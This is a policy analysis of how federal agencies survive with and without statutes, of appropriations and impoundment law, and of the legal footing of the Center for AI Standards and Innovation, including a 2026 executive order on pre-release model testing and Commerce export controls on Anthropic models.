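Scholars long assumed that federal agencies almost never close. The best evidence was Herbert Kaufman's book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the agencies inside executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 421 agencies had closed. About 15% of the 1923 group were gone by 1973, an average closure rate of roughly 0.3% a year. Kaufman also found no difference in survival between agencies with a statute and those without one.

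Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, explained why these figures are too low. Kaufman looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed every agency that opened and closed between those years, including most of the short-lived ones. He also left out every agency outside the departments.

Lewis instead used the United States Government Manual, the government's official directory, which lists terminated agencies in an appendix. Of the 426 agencies in the data, all of which began between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the end of 1997, or 59% (the article prints 62%, apparently by mistake). On average, almost 4% of operating agencies ended each year, more than ten times the rate in Kaufman's data.

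Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, nor did moving an agency intact into a larger one. By this definition, the AI Safety Institute would count as a survivor, because it stayed inside NIST when its name and tasks changed in 2025.

Many of the agencies that were terminated had their work passed to a successor. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. But when the Bureau of Mines closed in the same period, most of its functions ended too.

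Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model to find out what made termination more likely. This statistical method compares the agencies that end at a given age with those still running at that age, and estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the risk of ending. After accounting for war, unemployment, party control, the agency's size and whether it was meant to be temporary, Lewis found that agencies created by statute had about half the risk of termination that other agencies had at the same age.

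An agency's annual risk of termination was 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, because an agency's defenders then had less chance of holding either branch. The AI Safety Institute began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress, and in January 2025 it faced a Republican president and a Republican Congress. On Lewis's figures, these two changes together would roughly triple an agency's annual risk. Given that risk and its lack of a statute, the institute did better than agencies of its type usually do.

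Lewis gives the example of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research body that made enemies through its work. Its forecasts of cotton prices annoyed members of Congress, and Southern conservatives resented the racial content of a survey it had made in Mississippi. When President Eisenhower took office in 1953, his Agriculture Secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other services. A centre that tests AI models could make enemies in the same way by publishing an accurate but unwelcome result.

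Lewis's data may fit CAISI poorly because they leave out research bodies, advisory committees and offices too small to be listed in the Government Manual. A testing centre with a few dozen staff might not have been included.

### Lifespans by type of origin

*Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis 2002) sorts 425 agencies from 1946 to 1995 by who created them and how. The executive branch created more than half of them. CAISI belongs with the agencies created by department order.

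| How the agency began | Number of agencies | Average years lasted | Share with their own line in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 | 71% |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 42% |
| Department order | 172 | 12.1 | 49% |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 18.6 | 87% |

These simple averages underestimate full lifespans because many of the agencies were still running when the data ended in 1997, so the comparison between the rows is more useful. Agencies that began with an executive order lasted half as long as statutory ones and were much smaller. Among those with their own budget line, the average first budget request was $174 million, compared with $4.1 billion for statutory agencies.

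Although presidents wrote the reorganisation plans, the agencies created under them lasted slightly longer than those Congress created by statute. With only 30 such agencies, this small difference means little, but they clearly lasted longer than other agencies created by the executive.

Statutory agencies often have other protections too, such as leaders with fixed terms or a limit on how many board members may come from one party. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tried to measure each protection separately, using nearly the same agencies and a model that predicts lifespan directly. A statute alone was associated with a lifespan about 1.6 times as long, a party-balance rule with one about three times as long, and exemption from normal review by the White House budget office with one about four times as long. The estimate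 for fixed terms was about 1.5 times and much less certain.

The party-balance figure needs correcting, however, because nearly all the agencies with a party-balance rule were boards or commissions, and that form of leadership by itself roughly halved an agency's lifespan. A commission with a party-balance rule was therefore only about 1.6 times as durable as an agency with a single head and no such rule.

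Lewis estimated from simulations that a statute raises an agency's chance of surviving fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and its chance of surviving fifty years by 20 to 30 points. The fifty-year figure looks too high, because in Lewis's main model a statute by itself can change the chance of survival by at most about 14 points at any age. The simulations may have included other protections that tend to come with a statute. The 10-to-15-point range is the safer guide for a bill that only established a body by name.

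### Programmes and executive orders

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, studied programmes instead of agencies. It followed the federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, and separated outright termination from substantial change. A speaker in a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarised the results. In each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of ending outright and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. About 15% end within twenty years. Programmes that last a decade are much more likely to continue unchanged, and the speaker said other scholars had since confirmed this pattern with different methods.

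The study did not compare statutory programmes with executive ones, so it cannot show how a statute affects survival. Its combined rate of programmes ending or changing is close to Lewis's 4% annual rate for agencies, as one would expect if most agency "deaths" are really reorganisations. A statutory AI centre would probably be more at risk of being turned into something else than of being abolished.

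Executive orders also last longer than most people expect. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis to study how long orders lasted before formal revocation between 1937 and 2013. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) corrected these data and extended them to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders in total. By then, presidents had never formally revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders.

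The chance that a president would revoke an order in the next full presidential term was 11%, and about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. That is a large relative increase, but even then most orders survived. Most revocations came from presidents of the same party as the one who had signed the order, and presidents revoked many of their own orders.

*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, gives a less reassuring picture because it includes partial changes. Later orders altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013. Presidents revoked 31% of all the orders, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group.

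The evidence on why presidents revoke orders is less reliable than the counts of revocations. When Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's analysis, they found that the original data credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. The estimated effects of divided government could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which other variables they included. Disagreement between the old president and the new one was the most reliable predictor of revocation. They also found that one order President Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for about 23% of the revocations in the original data. It cancelled more than 360 orders, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive".

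Reagan's mass revocation shows why an order's lifespan is a poor measure of a body's lifespan. An order can remain in force for decades after the body's work has ended. A president can also dismiss everyone who carries out an order without revoking it.

### Whether support explains the difference

Statutory agencies could last longer than those created by executive order even if statutes gave them no protection. This would happen if, for example, Congress created only popular agencies and presidents created all the unpopular ones by order. The way presidents create agencies suggests that this selection problem is serious.

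Howell and Lewis argue that presidents often act alone when an agency has enough support in Congress to get funding but too little to pass a bill creating it. In 1941, when no civil rights bill could pass, President Franklin Roosevelt created the Fair Employment Practices Commission to fight racial discrimination in the defence industry and funded it with money he controlled. A bill to put the commission in statute the next year never left committee, and the commission closed in 1946. Because it lacked both a statute and enough support in Congress, its closure doesn't show which it needed more.

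The studies vary in how far they account for political support. Howell and Lewis's average lifespans are not adjusted for it. Lewis's 2002 article adjusts for agency size and temporary purpose, which helps a little because large agencies tend to have more defenders. His 2004 article goes further, adjusting for the agency's type of work and whether the president and Congress belonged to different parties when it began. Alternative versions of that analysis added the distance between the president's and Congress's political views, the size of the majority in Congress and the year of creation. Statutory agencies lasted longer in every version.

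That is reasonably good evidence that a statute has some effect on how long an agency lasts. But Lewis concedes that he had no measure of an agency's support among the people it served, which would have been ideal. Two agencies can do similar work and begin in the same year under the same Congress, while only one has an industry that would fight for it.

Selection could also work in the opposite direction. Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), a book covering the same period, belongs to a line of research arguing that Congress protects an agency from presidents because it expects to disagree with them. If legislators reserve statutes for agencies that later presidents are likely to attack, statutory agencies face more danger than others, and a simple comparison would understate how much a statute protects an agency. This probably happens in some cases, but it seems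 less common than the simpler pattern, in which a bill passes because many people like what the agency does.

Agencies created by reorganisation plans lasted about as long as statutory agencies. Congress had a chance to reject most of these plans, which suggests that its acceptance matters a good deal even without an ordinary statute. This is only a rough check, because these agencies were also more likely to have their own budget line, and Congress ratified all the plans in 1984.

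Statute and support are also hard to separate because a statute can produce support. In both of his articles, Lewis points out that an agency with a statute has two sets of natural allies in Congress, the committee that wrote its law and the committee that funds it. An agency without a statute usually has only the funding committee.

The halved risk is therefore best understood as the combined effect of a law and the support needed to pass one. A bill that Congress passed after a long public campaign would probably give CAISI much of that benefit. If the same text passed as part of a thousand-page defence bill, and few legislators noticed or cared about it, the historical average would be a less reliable guide.

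### Four bodies that began without a statute

Individual cases show better than averages why agencies created by executive action survive, but famous cases are a biased sample. Lewis notes that people remember the old agencies that still exist and forget those that closed, such as the Grain Futures Administration. Three of these four cases are well-known survivors.

**The National Security Agency.** President Truman created the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, with a secret memorandum in October 1952. The agency was already well established when Congress passed a law in 1959 that dealt mainly with its staff and the secrecy of its work. It has survived eleven changes of party in the White House, most likely because every new president wants the intelligence. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Thrower said many executive orders last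 for a similar reason, because presidents keep the ones that expand their authority or help with their own agenda. CAISI could last for the same reason if presidents came to rely on its tests.

President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with a reorganisation plan in 1970, combining existing programmes, staff and budgets from several departments. Congress then passed a series of major laws, beginning with the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970, that gave duties directly to the agency's Administrator. Those duties became the EPA's strongest legal protection, because within a few years closing the agency would have meant rewriting much of American environmental law.

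The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to work in poorer countries, shows how an executive order can lead to a statute. In 1960, Senator Hubert Humphrey and Representative Henry Reuss introduced legislation only to study the idea, and Republicans dismissed it as a "juvenile experiment". President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order in March 1961. According to Howell and Lewis, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers at work in eight countries by the time Congress took up a statute, which it passed that September. Opponents in Congress could no longer stop the program without bringing volunteers home.

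*Persistent unilateral action*, a mathematical study of interest groups and presidential power, describes how a president can act for a group that is too weak to win a law. The action strengthens the group, and opposition later softens. Even with a statute, the Peace Corps lost its independence in 1971, when Nixon folded it into a larger volunteer agency called ACTION. Congress restored its independence in 1981.

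President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyber incidents. Its part-time members came from government and private companies. The board had no power to compel evidence, but its 2024 report on a Chinese hack of Microsoft's email service was unusually blunt about the company's failings. It was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, when the department dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of the AI Safety and Security Board.

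The board had far less protection from abolition than the Peace Corps had after six months. It had no large workforce of its own, and nobody outside government depended on it for money or services. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents were less likely to revoke orders that directly moved or committed government property and personnel. They put most task forces and advisory commissions in the more easily reversed group.

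A statute might not have saved the investigation. The department could still have removed all the members on the same day unless the law had also given them fixed terms or limited the grounds for dismissing them.

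## How funding differs with and without authorisation

A body that no president can close still needs money from Congress every year, and Congress often provides much less than it has authorised. For fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, Congress had authorised $93.7 million for NIST's AI programme (which includes CAISI) but appropriated only $51 million. NIST committed just $38.2 million, about 41% of the authorised amount, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

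CAISI has no authorisation of its own, and some of its supporters in Congress want one partly because they think it needs a much larger budget. An authorisation might help, but funding depends on authorisation much less than the rules of Congress imply.

### The path of a dollar

Congress authorises and provides money through different committees. For NIST, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write the laws that set out the agency's duties and suggest how much funding it should receive. The two Appropriations Committees then decide how much to put in the annual spending bill.

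After the president signs that bill, the Office of Management and Budget apportions the money, which means releasing it in instalments, often by quarter or by project. NIST divides its share among its units and then obligates the money, for instance by signing a contract or hiring a scientist. The Treasury pays when payment is due.

CAISI is weakest at the appropriation stage. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a budget hearing, shows that NIST has three accounts. CAISI is funded from the largest, which pays for NIST's research and received about $1.25 billion for fiscal 2026. Congress put its instructions about CAISI in an explanatory statement published alongside the spending act. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work,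 of which "up to" $10 million is for work through CAISI.

The statement therefore sets a minimum for the AI programme as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI. NIST could spend $2 million on CAISI and the rest on other AI research and still follow the statement.

The statement also has less legal force than a statute. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a programme for disabled Native American children that the Indian Health Service had run for years and then ended. Congressional committees had repeatedly expressed support for the programme, but the appropriations acts had never mentioned it. The Court held that an agency that receives a lump-sum appropriation may decide how to divide it, and that courts cannot review that decision.

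Agencies usually follow explanatory statements anyway, because the people who write them also write next year's budget. Spending acts also commonly require an agency to notify the Appropriations Committees before it reorganises or moves large sums between programmes, though this only gives the committees time to object. In April 2026, NIST sent them a notice about a planned reorganisation.

A law establishing CAISI would not by itself change any of this. The centre would have a firm claim to funding only if Congress named it and specified an amount in the appropriations act, which Congress could do without passing a separate statute.

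### The House rule on unauthorised spending

Under Rule XXI of the House of Representatives, a general appropriations bill may not fund something that no existing law authorises. Any amount above the authorised level also counts as unauthorised. Any member can raise a point of order (an objection that the bill breaks the rule), and the presiding officer can then strike the item.

In practice the House usually waives the rule. The House Rules Committee drafts the terms of floor debate for most appropriations bills, and those terms normally protect unauthorised items from objection. The rule also doesn't apply to continuing resolutions, the stopgap laws that keep the government running when Congress has not finished its spending bills. The Senate's rule is looser and applies mainly to amendments.

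The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 authorisations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. Congress had nonetheless appropriated $494 billion for 2026 in connection with 512 of them. The best-known case is veterans' medical care, which Congress still funds although its authorisation expired in 1998.

CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* counted 1,108 expired authorisations, 428 of them associated with $510 billion. The number of expired authorisations rose by 31% in three years, while the associated funding barely changed. Congress seems to be getting worse at renewing authorisations but no less willing to spend.

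These figures cover expired authorisations, and many of the bodies involved still have a permanent law establishing them. The figures are therefore less informative about a body like CAISI, which never had such a law. NIST's AI programme is a closer comparison. Its funding authorisation ended with fiscal 2025, and Congress then raised its budget from $51 million to $56 million.

Even without waivers, the rule would pose little threat to CAISI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised money for NIST's laboratories through fiscal 2027, and the spending bill gives those laboratories a lump sum. As long as CAISI appears only in the explanatory statement, the bill contains no CAISI item for a member to strike.

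### A 1944 limit on agencies without approval

An older law, section 1347 of title 31 of the US Code, could in theory cause more trouble. It bars any agency that has existed for more than a year from spending money on its expenses unless Congress has specifically appropriated money for it or authorised the spending. Other agencies may not get around the ban by paying for substantially the same work.

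Senator Richard Russell of Georgia proposed the original version in 1944, targeting President Roosevelt's Fair Employment Practices Commission. The commission had not needed to ask Congress for its budget until the amendment passed. Congress then gave it $500,000 for the first year and $250,000 for the second, its final year.

CAISI opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, so it is old enough for section 1347 to apply. Title 31 also defines "agency" to include any "instrumentality" of the government. On a literal reading, one could argue that CAISI needs Congress's specific approval, and that a phrase in an explanatory statement isn't enough.

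The better reading is that section 1347 does not apply to a unit inside NIST. Congress established NIST by statute and funds it every year, and CAISI spends money as part of NIST. If every office inside a department counted as a separate agency, a large share of federal offices would become unlawful after one year, including many that department heads properly created under their general powers. Russell was trying to stop presidents from running free-standing bodies without asking Congress for money.

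The answer could change if a president turned CAISI into a separate White House office but kept paying for it from NIST's account. That would look much more like the arrangement Russell objected to, and a statute authorising the new office would then have real value.

### What CAISI has, and what it might get

CAISI's only appropriation for fiscal 2026 is the "up to $10 million" in the explanatory statement. Transformer puts the centre's total funding for the year at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. The General Services Administration runs this fund to help agencies upgrade their computer systems.

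The $15 million figure is approximate. NIST's tables include a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration for IT modernisation in fiscal 2025 and none in 2026. If that transfer was part of the loan, CAISI may have less than $15 million this year. The loan is also temporary, so CAISI cannot plan to pay permanent staff with it.

In its April 2026 budget request, the administration proposed to raise CAISI's funding from a base of $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million to research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the 2027 figure as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment for the whole AI programme.

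The request includes 34 new posts, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. The technical posts would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year, far below what leading AI companies offer. Pay and benefits account for only about $5 million of the increase. Much of the rest is for research contracts, outside services and equipment.

NIST also set a target for CAISI to publish eight testing reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. Two months later, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. A bigger budget would pay for more testing, but the public might see very few of the results.

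Congress has not yet passed a full-year appropriation for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The main spending bill for NIST, *H.R. 8845* (2026), came out of the House Appropriations Committee in May. It would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, down from $843.9 million in 2026, according to Gates and Szakal. Within that smaller total, any increase for CAISI would have to come from other NIST research. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators released their own proposals in November.

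NIST is operating under a stopgap funding measure that lasts until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate and prevent them from starting new activities. CAISI is therefore probably still receiving about $10 million a year, and the 34 new posts will have to wait.

### The $20 million ceiling

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient", according to Roll Call. He offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year.

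Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule, citing two people familiar with the negotiations. They said the rule stops a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. They also said it blocked amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't quite match Roll Call's report from the meeting. But the House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also hinted at a procedural obstacle. He supported a higher amount but wanted to authorise the centre in a way that would "not undermine future progress on the bill".

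Nobody in this debate has published a detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. Obernolte conceded that it was "not possible right now" to know the exact amount, though FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a page of news summaries, reports that he told a hearing the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year. The House Science Committee's bill text (2026) provides for a study to recommend a funding level. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the centre, but they have not introduced it.

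| Proposal | Per year | Total over fiscal 2027–2032 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation, if Congress repeated it | Up to $10 million | Up to $60 million | Stopgap funding until December 11 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | $120 million | Through committee, not law |
| President's fiscal 2027 request, if Congress granted and repeated it | $27 million | $162 million | Congress has not decided |
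| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | $600 million | Withdrawn |

Neither the $120 million nor the $600 million is money CAISI can already spend. Enacting the committee's bill would not by itself change CAISI's budget, because Congress would still have to decide how much to provide in each of six years.

The bill would also authorise $20 million for CAISI in 2027, less than the $27 million the president has requested. Under House Rule XXI, a member could object to a line giving CAISI the full $27 million because it would exceed the authorisation. The House could waive the rule, and a lump sum for NIST might avoid the issue. Even then, sceptical appropriators could cite the authorised amount as a reason to stop at $20 million. Supporters who expect CAISI's budget to grow therefore have reason to prefer a higher authorised amount or a bill that doesn't specify one.

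### A statute without a budget

The Office of Technology Assessment shows that a statute alone cannot keep an agency running. Congress created it in 1972 to give members independent advice on scientific and technical questions. Over about two decades it produced some 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. By the mid-1990s it cost around $22 million a year.

After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they looked for cuts to Congress's own budget, and some of them considered the Office of Technology Assessment slow or biased. They stopped funding its work without repealing its statute, and it closed in September 1995.

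The Technology Assessment Act is still in the US Code, so the Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law, although it has had no staff for 31 years. Congress could reopen it with a single appropriation, without a new law to establish it, and several members have tried. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $6 million to restart the office, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

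The office's closure shows that Congress can close a statutory body without the debate that a repeal would attract. A centre with a statute and a $10 million budget would be easy to drop from a spending bill worth tens of billions of dollars, especially if few members knew what it did. The office worked for Congress, so its closure does not show what a hostile president could do.

### Money that Congress provides and the president withholds

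Presidents sometimes refuse to spend money that Congress has appropriated, which is called impoundment. President Nixon did this on a large scale in the early 1970s, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act gives a president two lawful ways to hold money back:

- A deferral delays spending within the fiscal year. The president must notify Congress and may use a deferral only for limited reasons, such as preparing for contingencies, and not because he dislikes the programme.
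- A rescission cancels the money permanently. The president sends Congress a proposal and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers it. Unless Congress passes a law approving the cancellation, he must then release the money.

In a pocket rescission, the president proposes cancelling funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before the 45-day period ends. The money is then lost even if Congress never approves the cancellation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, considers this illegal, but the Trump administration argues that the Act allows it.

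In late August 2025, President Trump used the method to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of it due to expire on September 30. Aid groups sued, and a federal district judge ordered the administration to commit the money before the deadline. On September 26 the Supreme Court paused that order for about $4 billion of the aid, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought the government had shown enough, at this early stage, that the 1974 Act prevents private groups from bringing this kind of suit. It also cited possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs.

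The Court called its order preliminary and did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful. But the deadline passed a few days later, so in practice the order settled the matter for that money. If the Court adopts the same view of the Act in a final ruling, the main person able to sue over an impoundment would be the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office and has hardly ever used that power.

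An authorising statute offers little protection here. The foreign aid programmes had statutes and appropriations, and the president withheld the money anyway.

CAISI's money is safer than foreign aid from a late rescission proposal because Congress has normally let NIST keep its laboratory funding until the agency spends it. NIST carried about $81 million of unspent money in its main research account from fiscal 2025 into 2026. A late proposal would delay such money but not make it expire. The Office of Management and Budget could still release it slowly, which could make it harder for a small centre to hire people who have other offers.

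An administration could defund CAISI more easily by telling NIST to spend the money on other AI research than by impounding it. Congress set only a maximum for CAISI, so NIST would be spending the appropriation lawfully and the president would have nothing to rescind. In this respect, CAISI is weaker than a body with its own line in the appropriations act. To defund such a body, the administration would have to withhold the money openly, which would give Congress and its auditors a specific action to object to.

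Congress is still arguing about how far to restrict such practices. In *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (November 2026), the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which advocates for research funding, described both the amounts and the protective language for fiscal 2027 as unsettled.

### Whether appropriators favour authorised bodies

Supporters of codifying CAISI often treat a statute as a route to a larger budget. Obernolte and Babin spoke in June as if the authorised amount would largely decide what the centre could do. Lewis's point that a statute gives an agency a second friendly committee in Congress lends the idea some academic support. CBO describes a specific authorised amount as "explicit guidance" to the Appropriations Committees.

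There is little direct evidence on how authorisation affects funding. In Howell and Lewis's data, statutory agencies were more likely than departmental ones to have their own budget line, but they also tended to be much larger, and Congress is more likely to give a large agency its own line however it was created. The data therefore do not show that a small unit would get more money if a statute authorised it.

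Congress often provides less money than it has authorised. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised about $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2026, and Congress provided about $8.8 billion, less than half. NIST's AI programme received 54% of its authorised amount in 2025. Both had statutes, recent authorisations and bipartisan support.

The fiscal 2027 request shows that a president's budget need not favour programmes established by statute. The administration proposed to cut NIST's total budget by more than half and to end all federal funding for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers improve their factories. Congress established that programme by statute in 1988, and it received $175 million in 2026, more than seventeen times CAISI's maximum. NIST requested a programme increase only for AI, and all of that increase was for CAISI,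 which has no statute.

House appropriators rejected the proposed closure and kept the partnership's funding at $175 million. This could be evidence that they protect programmes authorised by statute. A simpler explanation is that the partnership has centres in every state, so nearly every member of Congress represents manufacturers who would notice if it closed. The statute and the manufacturers probably both helped, but one case is not enough to separate their effects.

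A statute might help CAISI in a close budget decision, mainly by giving the Science Committee a reason to argue for its funding every year. The statute is unlikely to raise that funding from $10 million to $100 million unless the appropriators already want to spend that much. CAISI lacks the political support that factories or local centres would bring, and its strongest argument for more money in 2027 is probably that the president has asked for it.

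## Legal authority and legitimacy without an Act of Congress

A bigger budget would let CAISI run more tests, but it would not give the centre a right to see anybody's model. A company could still say no. People who argue about whether a federal AI body needs a statute often merge this problem of legal authority with two others:

- Legal authority is what the law lets a body require or forbid.
- Democratic legitimacy depends on who approved the body's mandate and how openly they did it.
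- Practical standing is whether companies, other agencies and foreign governments act on what the body tells them.

A body can have one of these without the others. The National Hurricane Center cannot order anyone to evacuate, for example, but governors and mayors act on its forecasts. CAISI was supposed to work similarly. In 2026, though, the government began to control the release of AI models by other means, none of which Congress had voted on.

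### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, tried to give the government a legal right to information about very large models. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

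The order relied on the Defense Production Act, the law on supplies for national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information to administer the Act, with criminal penalties for refusing. Commerce had long used it to survey industries that supply the military. Commerce argued that the armed forces would depend on advanced AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies could produce it and whether it was safe and reliable. The Biden White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had already used the Act to compel some reports. A rule Commerce proposed that September would have made the reports quarterly.

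Critics objected that this stretched the Act. Congress wrote it to deal with shortages and production, and a chatbot's safety results reveal little about whether the Pentagon can buy enough of what it needs. If "national defence" covers a general-purpose commercial product, a president could demand regular reports from almost any industry. The defenders' best reply is that section 705 is broadly worded and that the order required only information, making it a recurring survey of a technology the military was already buying. That reply seems reasonable for the reports, but it would not have supported a power to block a model. No court settled the matter before President Trump revoked the order and froze the rule.

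CAISI's testing agreements avoid this legal doubt because they are voluntary, but that also makes them weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not cover every leading company or provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has since signed agreements with more companies.

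### The order of June 2, 2026

Executive Order 14409 kept to the voluntary approach and moved much of the work to the security agencies. The order, as the White House issued it, sets out a process with three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
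2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30-day period runs only until the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer and the government could agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely.

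Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. This was partly a legal necessity because, as Just Security explains, the order invokes no particular statute, and without one the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement. The order also provides no new money and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, though most executive orders include similar wording.

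The order leaves a lot to the officials who carry it out. It does not define a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if big developers do not take part or 30 days proves too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centres, and published criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not provide.

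The testing framework that the White House finished in August could have answered some of these questions, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on October 13. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Although the framework is voluntary, companies that haven't read it cannot easily plan around it.

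### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, Commerce imposed one on a single company, Anthropic. In a letter signed on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

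Commerce normally controls exports by publishing lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. It can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the lists don't cover. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. The Anthropic directive differed from those earlier letters in its breadth.

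According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Three steps in the argument are open to doubt.

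**Whether a model is controlled technology.** The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. The letter did not identify which controlled item the models were required for. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" and the facts "murky". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses his suggestion that individual outputs might qualify as technology, since an answer could contain information needed to build a controlled item. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not mention outputs.

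The weakest step is probably treating remote use of a model as an export. A user gets answers to prompts but never receives the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would extend the controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that current law does not reach it, though the evidence is modest because Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt. Commerce could answer that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which involves asking the model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds a close parallel in ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat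 showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The third doubt is that the letter covered every foreign person everywhere, while the military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

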